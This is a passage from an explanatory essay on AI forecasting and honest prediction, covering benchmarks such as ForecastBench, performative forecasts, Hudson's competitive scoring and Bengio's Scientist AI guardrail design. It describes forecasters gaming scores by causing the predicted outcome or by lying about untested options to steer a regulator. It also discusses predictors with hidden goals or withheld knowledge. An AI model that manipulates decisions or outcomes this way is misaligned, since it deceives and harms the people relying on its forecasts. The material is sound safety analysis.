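A single outcome always favours one of the extreme forecasts, and 0.7 comes out ahead only over many similar questions.

Levy's models drifted towards answering 50% when trained on outcomes, which raised doubts about whether such training could work on real events, but later results are better. Chandak and colleagues trained a model that matched much larger commercial models on questions about May to August 2025. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses 965 questions left out of training to compare models trained with several scoring rules. All of them had better Brier scores and calibration than the original model. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on a logarithmic score had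 the best calibration.

Researchers can also use outcomes to test whether discussion makes forecasts more accurate. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, let groups of three models read one another's forecasts and reasoning on 202 resolved questions and then revise their own. When three different models had the same information, their median forecast improved by about 4% on a logarithmic score (p = 0.017). Groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

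### Market prices in place of outcomes

Developers often want to know how good a model is before its questions resolve. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that uses human credences to assess models in the meantime. Every two weeks, models answer questions about future events. Half of the questions concern figures in public databases, such as the number of riots in a country. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

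The method in the 2024 paper scores a forecast on an unresolved market question by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day. Once the question resolves, the outcome replaces the crowd's forecast and the score becomes final. Suppose the crowd's forecast for an event is 60% and a model with better information forecasts 90%. That model's penalty is 0.09, while a model that copied the crowd's 60% has a penalty of zero. If the traders then get the same information and the crowd's forecast rises to 95%, the first model's penalty falls to 0.0025 and the copying model's rises to 0.1225. If the event happens, their final penalties are 0.01 and 0.16.

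Karger and colleagues defend the provisional scores by arguing that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as resolution nears. This argument is weaker for a question that resolves in ten years, because the crowd forecast may stay wrong for most of that time. Until it moves, the benchmark scores models on how closely they match human credences.

A model can also score well after resolution by copying market prices, because those prices are quite accurate. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that GPT-4.5 had the best market score of any model mainly because it repeated the prices in its instructions. Its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

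Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much credit copying earns. The benchmark's main leaderboard now subtracts the market's own squared error on each question from the forecaster's, to adjust for difficulty. It then converts the average to a scale on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores about 50. These were the scores on resolved market questions in August 2026:

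| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the leading AI system | 76.6 |

A forecaster that just copies the market price gets almost four fifths of the way from a score of 50 to the top score. The test models would have done better if they had repeated the price unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than a forecaster that copies the price.

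Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the day their forecasts were due. After allowing for the number of comparisons, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. The comparison is demanding because the forecasters saw a price that was ten days older. Still, a respectable score on market questions may mostly reflect what traders already believed. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend giving models the market's forecasts openly and measuring how much the models improve on them.

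### AI systems against the best human forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' results come from a single round in 2024, and that the comparison with today's systems relies on statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

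Live tournaments avoid that problem. The forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of AI systems with ten professional forecasters, also scored as a team, on 99 questions in the first months of 2026. The AI team scored 1.25 points lower (95% confidence interval from 4.87 points lower to 2.37 points higher), compared with 20 points lower in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. In September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

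Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. But it concludes that AI systems are now close to human performance and can read far more than people can. One system worked through election results published in Amharic to answer one question. By November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* judged that specialised AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind.

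Betting tests a forecaster against both the market and the truth, since she makes money on average only if she is more accurate than the market price. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, gained 6% on $100,000 in about three months. These results are impressive, but people are more likely to hear about traders who won than about those who lost.

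Selecting the top scorer can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues point out that many political questions depend on the same election. Suppose a contest has a hundred questions that all resolve "yes" if one party wins and "no" if the other does, and each party has an even chance. Someone who answers 50% throughout gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who answers 100% throughout has an expected score of 0.5, which is twice as bad, but has a 50% chance of getting a perfect score and winning the contest. A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts when forecasters care about their average score, but not when they care only about coming first.

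### Automated questions and mistaken resolutions

Writing good forecasting questions and finding out the answers takes people a lot of time. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave both tasks to language models that can search the web. In the autumn of 2025, the models drafted 14,073 questions about events due by the end of the year, mostly based on news articles, and kept 1,499 after strict checks. In January 2026, three copies of a system using Gemini 3 Pro researched each outcome, and one using Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 questions where the three disagreed.

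An expert forecaster then checked 100 of the resolutions by hand and found two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have annulled because nobody could settle them. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that the system resolves 4.9% of questions wrongly (95% interval 1.6–9.8%) and that 3.9% of its questions need annulment. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has annulled about 8% of them. In a separate review, expert forecasters judged that flaws made 12 of 149 questions unlikely to resolve properly.

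Even a small error rate matters for rare events. If 5% of labels are reversed at random, an event with a 1% chance of happening gets the label "yes" with probability

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059,

so a model trained on such labels learns to answer about 6%. Some of the real errors also follow a pattern. One question asked whether the American government would sanction at least five people or entities connected with Venezuela, and the answer was in a database that the Gemini systems could not search properly. They found no news of it and wrongly concluded that it had not happened. A model trained on many resolutions of this kind would learn to predict what the resolver concludes, much as a human simulator does with people.

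People who resolve forecasting questions make mistakes too. Paleka and colleagues mention repeated disputes over how Polymarket settled its questions. Precise wording reduces disputes but can change the question. For example, an official who wants to know whether two countries are at war may instead get a question about whether their armies killed a hundred soldiers by June.

### Information from after the forecast date

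*AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents on resolved questions and shows that its reward encourages honest forecasts, provided that the model has no information about the outcome from after the forecast date. This condition is hard to meet when the events have already happened.

The model may have read about an event in its original training data. Developers usually publish a date after which a model should know nothing, but Paleka and colleagues found signs that these dates are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023 denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date and place. (It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed the possibility.)

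Search engines also leak later information. Web pages change while their publication dates stay the same, and search engines rank old pages using newer data. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and found the city's virology institute near the top, although it became world-famous only during the pandemic. Chandak and colleagues avoided live search for this reason and used monthly archives of news articles. They used articles only up to a month before each question resolved, which also guards against articles that report an event early, but the model then lacks news that a real forecaster would have had.

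Sometimes a question reveals its own answer. If a test from 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, a model can work out that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have come before 2026. Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected gave away the answer more directly. When they trained a model on these questions without correcting them, it became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for hints.

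Training itself can leak information. If a model is trained on a question about who won a presidential election and then on one about the winning party's primaries, the first answer reveals the nominee. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but each forecast is then only slightly ahead of the events the model has already trained on, so it isn't trained to forecast years ahead. *FutureWorld* avoids leaks from the future by using questions that are still open and waiting for their outcomes to train the model. Its model generally became more accurate over eight days of training, but a period that short provides outcomes only for events that resolve quickly.

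### Which questions resolve in time

Questions that have already resolved can be unrepresentative of those that have not. For example, if there are 100 questions about whether various events will happen before 2036, and 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over ten years, then three questions will have resolved after one year. All three will have resolved "yes", because no question can resolve "no" until the deadline. A model trained on these three would learn that such events always happen. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions Halawi and colleagues used had resolved early in this way, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. They advise using only questions whose answer would be known by now either way, which removes the bias but also excludes nearly every long-range question.

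News archives have a different bias, because journalists report what happened more often than what did not. A model that writes questions from the news may generate one about whether the police will find a body in a bin on a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Prediction markets reflect their users' interests, so Polymarket has many questions about sport and cryptocurrency. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark's database questions suit AI systems, which can use abundant historical data and clear base rates. Clients more often ask about unfamiliar situations with little data.

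Good results on short-term questions would matter more if they carried over to long-term ones. ForecastBench includes questions about periods of up to ten years, but it began in 2024, so none of its ten-year forecasts has come due. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a small test on whether the rate of respiratory infections in America will halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system put the probability at 7%, Preseen's at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster at between 5% and 10%. As with reciprocal scoring, their agreement does not show that they are right.

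Forecasters have predicted AI progress poorly even over short periods. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI did solve one. A single surprise is consistent with good calibration, but these forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. Forecasts usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works badly when the rate of change is increasing.

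Good results on ordinary questions also don't guarantee good results on conditional ones, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. The Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on these. It is now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to observe that decision's effect directly. This provides truth labels for questions that have none in the real world, although success in the game may not carry over to real forecasts either.

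### Forecasts that change outcomes

The cases so far have involved forecasts that don't affect the event they predict. Researchers call a forecast performative when publishing it changes the outcome. For example, customers who believe a forecast that their bank will fail may withdraw their money, and the bank could then fail because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once.

Suppose an AI system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 50%, customers stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 98% chance of failing. Forecasts of 10% and 98% are both perfectly calibrated, because each causes customers to behave in a way that makes it correct, so aiming for the truth is not enough to determine which one the system should publish.

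The Brier score does favour one of them. With a forecast of 10%, the expected penalty is

0.10 × 0.90² + 0.90 × 0.10² = 0.09,

and with a forecast of 98% it is

0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² = 0.0196.

The system gets a better score by predicting the bank's failure and so causing it. A forecaster who correctly reports a probability p expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Hudson (2025) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that strictly proper scoring rules share this feature, so they reward making an event more predictable whenever the forecast can affect it. This resembles belief steering, except that the system changes the world instead of a person's credence.

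In other cases no forecast can be right. In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One group of patients has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast of 90% is too high because they then get the care, and a forecast of 20% is too low because they don't. Forecasting exactly 70% gives the lowest expected Brier penalty, but that is the highest forecast that still leaves them without the care, and 90% of them die.

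A system trained only on old questions gets no direct reward for influencing events, but Hudson describes ways the problem could still arise. The system might have learned to choose whichever forecast it expects to score best, and do the same for events it can influence. Competition between companies might also favour systems whose forecasts happen to make events more predictable. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Mantic says that customers use its forecasts in trading decisions, which probably have a small effect on markets already. If developers score or train the same system on market prices, it can earn a better score by moving the price towards its own forecast.

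### Making forecasters compete

One possible remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action that someone might take in response. If a regulator can either lend to a struggling bank or arrange its sale, she asks for the bank's chance of survival under each option. The forecaster no longer has to guess how she will react, but it can still influence which option she chooses.

Suppose a bank would survive with probability 0.50 if the regulator lends to it and 0.25 if she arranges a sale. An honest forecaster reports both numbers, so the regulator makes the loan, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely puts the chance of survival with a loan at 0.20, the regulator chooses the sale. The forecaster was honest about the sale, so its expected penalty falls to 0.1875, and nobody tests its lie about the loan. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm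 that no scoring rule of the usual kind, which treats all outcomes alike, can prevent this if there is one forecaster and the regulator always takes the option that looks best.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each by how much more accurate it is than the others. For each option, the regulator considers only the most favourable forecast, and then she picks the best option. With two forecasters, this changes the incentives in three ways:

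- If only one forecaster claims that the loan gives a 20% chance, the other's honest 50% still leads the regulator to lend. The first then expects to do worse than its rival by (0.20 − 0.50)² = 0.09.
- If one exaggerates the sale's chances to 60%, the regulator arranges the sale, and that forecaster expects to do worse by (0.60 − 0.25)² = 0.1225.
- If both claim that the loan gives a 20% chance, the regulator arranges the sale and neither gains an advantage. Either could then switch to the honest 50%, get the loan chosen and beat the other by 0.09.

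When two forecasters compete so that one's gain is the other's loss, neither gains by steering the regulator towards a more predictable outcome, because predictability helps both equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the regulator chooses the option she would have preferred if she had known the true probabilities. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can produce this result whatever the regulator's preferences. Developers are therefore unlikely to get honest forecasts of this kind by accident.

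Hudson also tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where ordinary training rewarded models for influencing decisions. Models trained this way became better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but worse at predicting the outcomes of the others, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Competitive training prevented this and also reduced the influence on decisions of models that had already learned to exert it.

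The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The method still worked in the experiment when the two forecasts differed slightly, but real forecasters may disagree about much more. The regulator must also follow the decision rule, which means ignoring a pessimistic forecast whenever a more hopeful one exists, and she may find that hard when a bank is about to fail. Forecasters have a weaker incentive to be honest about options she does not take, since no outcome tests those forecasts. She can strengthen that incentive by choosing at random among the options she considers acceptable.

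The list of options must also include every way the forecasts could affect the outcome. In the bank run, the customers react to the forecasts, and they don't follow any agreed decision rule. The regulator could keep the forecasts private, or treat "publish a warning" and "say nothing" as two of her options and ask for the bank's chance of survival under each. If the forecasts leak to the customers, a prediction of failure can again cause the run.

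## Scientist AI, a design that aims at truth

Training on outcomes works only for questions whose answers eventually become known. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a design, Scientist AI, that would aim at the truth on other questions too. It would learn from much the same text as today's language models, but developers would first mark every item as either a fact or something that somebody said. The model would then look for the unstated facts that best explain these facts and statements. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

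*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Developers train it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach by applying Bayes' rule to the whole dataset, starting from a broad range of hypotheses and favouring simple ones. In the notation of the first section, this is P(T = 1 | X), the best forecast under the truth target. This probability can still be far from the truth value, because even a perfect reasoner draws wrong conclusions from misleading data. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates this probability and does not adjust its answers to bring about any outcome.

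### Facts and things people said

Direct measurements, the results of running computer programs, and proven statements enter the dataset as facts. Everything else enters as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular place and time. Such a record can be true even when the source is wrong. Bengio and colleagues give an example from the Flat Earth Society, which stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. From this record, the model has to accept only that the society said so. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues make the same point about Ptolemy in *The Scientist AI*. It is true that he wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though it does not.

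A component called the Explainer then proposes unstated facts that could account for each record. If the record is that someone claimed X, the Explainer must propose "X is true", and it can add other explanations, such as that the speaker had something to sell. The Predictor gives each proposed fact a probability, and training favours probabilities that predict the records well and do not contradict one another. The model therefore has to give X a probability even if nobody has checked it. After training, a user can ask either whether X is true or whether somebody would say it.

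### A thousand posts making a false claim

Consider the false claim that lowering the speed limit increased road deaths. A thousand posts on a drivers' forum make this claim, and they account for 98% of the posts there. The model starts with a probability of 0.1 that the claim is true. It estimates that the forum would fill up with such posts with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false, since many drivers resent the limit anyway. (All these numbers are invented.) The model would therefore have expected to see such a forum with probability

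0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63,

and after seeing it, the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.09/0.63 ≈ 0.14. The dataset also contains the city's count of road deaths, which enters as a measurement. The count fell, which is five times as likely if the claim is false, so the probability drops to 0.03.

| Question | After the posts | After the posts and the count of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Will the next post on the forum make the claim? | 0.98 | 0.98 |
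| Is the claim true? | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Is the claim true, if every post counts as separate evidence? | 0.9996 | 0.998 |

A model trained only to continue text from the forum would learn the numbers in the first row. Marking the data lets us ask the second question separately, but does not guarantee a good answer. In the last row, the model treats each post as independent evidence that is only 1.01 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A thousand posts then multiply the odds by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000 and overwhelm the measurement. To avoid this, the model has to infer that the drivers copy one another or share a grievance.

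Bengio expects training to produce that kind of explanation. In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that even if many people called the Earth flat, the best explanation would be that they share a false belief, because this fits everything else we know about the planet. The interviewer objected that today's language models don't believe in a flat Earth either. Bengio agreed, but said the greater problem was that current models reproduce mistakes most people make, such as the biases behind discrimination.

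Those mistakes are also harder for Scientist AI. When nearly everyone believes a claim and few measurements bear on it, the simplest explanation for their belief may be that the claim is true. The starting probability also matters more in such cases. If the model had started at 0.5 in the speed-limit example, it would have ended at 0.23 instead of 0.03.

### The argument for accuracy

Bengio and colleagues argue that facts are a better explanation of what people say than other statements are. If a chemical is poisonous, that fact can explain laboratory reports, warning labels and newspaper articles in twenty languages. A theory built only from who said what would have to account for each of these separately. They therefore assume that facts will be central to the explanations that fit the data best. They also assume that the model will interpret statements as people intend them, and will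 express uncertainty about an ambiguous statement instead of confidently misreading it.

Bengio and colleagues also assume that the hypotheses the model can express include a correct one, that the dataset becomes more informative as it grows, and that the same kinds of causes will operate in the future as in the past. Finally, they assume that with enough computation the Predictor's answers come close to the posterior on all but a vanishingly small share of the questions users ask.

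They prove from this last assumption that unjustified confidence becomes rare. At one setting of their definition, the Predictor is overconfident if it gives a claim a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Either error is a gap of more than five percentage points between the prediction and the posterior. The assumption already states that gaps of any fixed size become rare, so the proof adds little. Nobody can calculate the posterior for a hard-to-verify claim to measure the gap.

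A second result deals with claims that remain uncertain whatever the data. It may be impossible to know today whether a drug will be approved, but "the posterior probability of approval is between 0.90 and 0.95" is a mathematical statement that is already true or false. The Predictor could in principle learn to judge such statements correctly. A guardrail could then rely on those judgments, even though they concern what the data support and not what will happen.

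### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

A forecaster that earns rewards for accuracy after its release can gain by making the world easier to predict, as in the bank run. Bengio and colleagues would prevent this by training the Predictor only on a fixed set of past records. Developers may not reward, rank or select versions of the Predictor according to what happens when people use its answers. For example, they may not release two versions for a month and keep the one whose forecasts turned out better. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance.

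The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Developers ask it how likely an event would be if the system announced a particular probability. A separate program, the Scaffold, then chooses what to announce by rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions as an open problem. The Scaffold also has the Predictor estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of harm compared with giving no answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that a recipe for a deadly toxin would work and a 30% chance that releasing that figure would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds the figure.

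Bengio and colleagues then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause serious harm despite these checks. They group all possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the posterior overall, and prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when the network's settings are random, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in training favours Predictors for the harm they would cause.

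They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might require it to wrongly approve 100 messages for each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. If the errors were not independent, R could be far larger. For example, a Predictor might approve all 10,000 messages because of a single false belief, that encouraging users to cut off their friends is harmless.

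In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio asked what evil could come from a randomly initialised neural network. Such a network could do very little harm, but it is also useless, and its answers are far from the posterior. The theorem requires dangerous Predictors to be rare among good Predictors too. Random settings almost never produce a good Predictor, so researchers cannot estimate the share of good Predictors that are dangerous by testing randomly drawn networks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they need this stronger claim and that nobody can calculate R or C directly. Testers could refute a low value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none would not confirm it.

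The theorem covers only harm that arises from hidden goals in the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and agents that developers might build on top of the Predictor. They also leave open whether the posterior would identify the relevant dangers, and whether someone could steer the posterior by choosing the data. They state what marking the data must achieve but give no finished method for marking it.

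### Who decides what counts as a fact?

The people who design the marking process decide which statements to mark as facts, and the rule that facts come from measurements, program results and proofs leaves them some discretion. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a fact but treat published scientific theories as things people said. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements, although researchers inferred this from many studies rather than measuring it directly. A similar inference about speed limits would be far more contested.

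Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors would make little difference, and that undisputed facts are easy to find in computer programs and machine-checked proofs. These mathematical examples mainly teach the model how to express a fact, so that users can later ask for facts about other subjects, such as psychology or politics. He was more cautious about scientific observations, which can be noisy or even fraudulent, and suggested that they might need a form of their own.

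A false record marked as factual could still do lasting damage, because the Predictor's target gives it a probability of 1, whatever the other records show. Suppose the city stops counting people who die more than a month after a crash. If "road deaths fell by a third" is entered as a fact, the model has to account for a fall that may not have happened. If the record is instead that the transport department reported a fall, the model can allow for a change in the department's method. Bengio and colleagues recommend marking records as factual conservatively and checking the data for suspicious observations. This helps, but it leaves fewer facts available on social and political questions.

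The interviewer suggested starting with statements that 99.9% of people would accept, as part of a plan for a rough first version that Bengio endorsed. This rule would be practical, but it would select facts by human agreement, so the truth target would depend on human credences for those statements. Any false statement that almost everyone accepts would enter the dataset as a fact.

### Informal and contested subjects

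For most questions about society, the dataset will contain many opinions and few measurements. The Explainer must consider whether each claim is true, which gives the model practice at using the factual form on these subjects. Bengio and colleagues also expect the structure of language to help because a model that understands "deaths fell" in a table of measurements should understand the same words in a political argument. They describe these expectations as premises that developers would have to test.

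Practice alone does not fix what the words mean. In the forum example, the model expected the posts with probability 0.63. It would make exactly the same prediction if it gave the claim a starting probability of 0.9 and thought the posts more likely when the claim was false:

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63.

This model has in effect swapped "true" and "false". The posts alone cannot reveal the mistake, but the count of deaths can, because it ties the words to a measurement. Paraphrases, contradictions and other claims that use the same words can also reveal it. Bengio and colleagues call this semantic anchoring, and it is weakest on subjects with few measurements. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) named a drift in meaning when asked which part of the plan might prove hard, and said he could not completely rule it out. He proposed checking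 the model's understanding against that of an ordinary language model. That could catch this swap, but might miss a model for which "true" had come to mean "widely accepted", since ordinary models also learn from what people write.

When the interviewer asked whether the method might fail outside the hard sciences, Bengio answered that it would fail by being unsure. The model would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which he considers the right response to a lack of information. Such uncertainty is much better than false confidence, especially when judging whether an action is safe. But an official who asks about a hundred policies and gets an answer near 0.5 every time learns almost nothing. The model could also be confidently wrong if its words have drifted in meaning.

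Bengio and colleagues avoid taking a position on whether moral claims have truth values by recording only that a person said "torture is wrong". They don't guarantee that the model would converge on moral truth, if it exists. But the marking process must still determine whether the sentence makes a claim about the world, because the Explainer has to consider "X is true" only for sentences that do. "Red is the best colour" is easy to classify as a preference, but "this tax is unfair" is harder because it may be a moral judgement, a prediction about who will pay, or both. LawZero suggests a more modest use, having the Predictor estimate whether an action would violate a principle that people have specified.

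### Withholding knowledge without stating falsehoods

A model that has learned to separate facts from statements might still take "true" to mean "what well-informed people would accept". It would then behave like the human simulator in the vault example, which reports what people would conclude about the diamond instead of where it is. Bengio accepts that his design does not fully solve this problem, but argues that the remaining failure is tolerable. According to the summary of his talk, "It may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie."

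He treats the Predictor as a classifier that can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". Its factual training examples are all correct, and people can deduce many of them from other facts. A capable model might learn to deduce things that people cannot, or it might learn to report only what people could deduce. Given a theorem that no human mathematician could prove, the first kind of model answers "true" and the second answers "unknown", but neither answers "false". A user can therefore trust a confident answer if the model has had enough data and computation, but cannot conclude anything from "unknown".

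The definition of overconfidence has the same asymmetry. If the posterior is 0.6, a Predictor output of 0.97 is the kind of error that should become rare, but the definition permits an output of 0.6 when the posterior is 0.97, even though that output leaves out information. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee is compatible with knowledge hidden inside the network.

The argument is convincing for mathematics because what people can prove is true. In other areas, people also believe false things. Someone who sees a perfect fake image of the diamond will say that the diamond is there, not answer "unknown". A model that had learned to report what people would *believe* would therefore state falsehoods with confidence, while one that had learned to report what they could *deduce* would only leave things out. Bengio's conclusion depends on training ruling out the first kind of model.

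The marked data rule out its crudest version. They contain many cases in which what people said conflicts with measurements, so a model that equated "true" with "what people say" would contradict those measurements. A model that equated "true" with "what the best-informed people believe" would be harder to detect, because it would fail only where the dataset includes a measurement that those people had not taken into account.

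Bengio and colleagues offer a further safeguard, the Explainer, which has to state its reasons in ordinary language. The Predictor gives each reason a probability, and training penalises reasons that do not support the conclusion. This would make it harder to hide a false answer behind a plausible explanation. The safeguard cannot reveal knowledge that the network cannot express in words, which the transistor trick in the vault might involve. It also cannot expose a view of the world that is mistaken but consistent.

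Withholding an answer is usually acceptable when the Predictor serves as a guardrail, because the Scaffold can refuse to allow an action if the Predictor does not know whether it is dangerous. But answering only some questions can mislead someone who wants to form a view. If the model confidently reports that road deaths fell but answers "unknown" on whether they fell equally in neighbouring cities, an official may credit the speed limit with more than it achieved, even though every confident answer she received was true.

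### Criticism and evidence so far

Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, reports two objections from critics. They doubt that the approach would be as technically sound in practice as on paper, and they think it may arrive too late because leading AI systems are improving so quickly and cost so much to match. The first objection is reasonable because the guarantees apply to a Predictor with enough data and computation, and nobody knows how much would be enough.

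Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI could use the same kinds of neural network as current models and should not cost much more to train. The interviewer pointed out that a developer who used it to monitor an equally capable conventional system would have to train two models, roughly doubling the computing cost. Bengio agreed, though he thought a guardrail could be smaller because it specialises in predicting harm.

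To save time, LawZero could take an existing language model and train it further on marked data. This would give up the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch, and the model would start with whatever it had learned from unmarked text. Bengio thinks the result would probably still be safe enough to be useful. He also believes the full design could be more capable than current models, because it has to reason in explicit steps. The interviewer doubted this, since companies would then have a strong reason to adopt the design. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already do.

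In that interview, Bengio described two kinds of planned experiment. LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also retrain larger existing models and measure whether they became less deceptive without losing ability. In early work, most of the openly available models that LawZero tried scored worse on standard tests after a little further training, whatever the training data. This makes it hard to tell whether the new method itself reduces ability. Bengio suspects that the models' developers had fitted them too closely to those tests.

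Bengio and colleagues report no experiments in their 2026 paper, and in November of that year Be Giant still described researchers as building the system. The paper proposes tests of whether the model gives consistent answers when someone rephrases or translates a claim, and whether it distinguishes "X" from "someone said X". A model that consistently mistook expert opinion for truth could pass all of these tests. Researchers could check for this error using beliefs that experts once shared but measurements later overturned. They would keep the experts' statements and the weaker evidence of the time in the training data, leave out the decisive measurements, and see whether the model's probability was closer to the truth than the experts' own.

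## A formal model of trust between a person and an AI

Suppose an AI system gives a probability of 0.8 that the lower speed limit saved lives, and the official who asked would have said 0.5. She cannot check the claim, so she has to judge the system instead. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) work out what she would have to believe about the system before she could reasonably use its credences in place of her own to make decisions. They call this condition total trust.

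### Total trust

A person totally trusts an expert if learning that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least t would always bring her own estimate to at least t. In symbols,

E[X | the expert expects X ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. The outer E is the person's own expectation, and "the expert expects X ≥ t" means that the expert's average estimate of X is t or more. If X is tomorrow's rainfall and she learns that a forecaster expects at least 10 mm, she must then expect at least 10 mm herself. A claim counts as a quantity that is 1 if true and 0 if false, so learning that the expert's credence is at least 0.8 must bring hers to at least 0.8. Applying the condition to −X gives its mirror image, in which a low estimate from the expert brings hers down.

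Dorst and colleagues prove that a person totally trusts an expert exactly when she is willing to let the expert make every decision for her. This means that, whatever the options, she expects the expert's choice to turn out at least as well as any single option she could pick herself. The expert must choose using the person's goals and the expert's own credences, so the two differ only in what they believe.

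The reason is easiest to see with two options, A and B. Let X be the amount by which A turns out better than B. The expert chooses A when it expects X to be at least 0. If she totally trusts the expert, she also expects X to be at least 0 in those cases, so she expects to lose nothing when it picks A. The same argument applies when it picks B. The proof for more than two options is longer.

If a person lacks total trust in an AI system, there is always some decision that she should keep for herself. Suppose the system's estimate of how many lives a policy would save will be either 100 or 60, and that if she learned the estimate was 100, she would expect the policy to save only 80. If the system has to choose between this policy and an alternative certain to save 95 lives, it will pick the policy whenever its estimate is 100. She would then expect the policy to save 15 fewer lives than the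 alternative.

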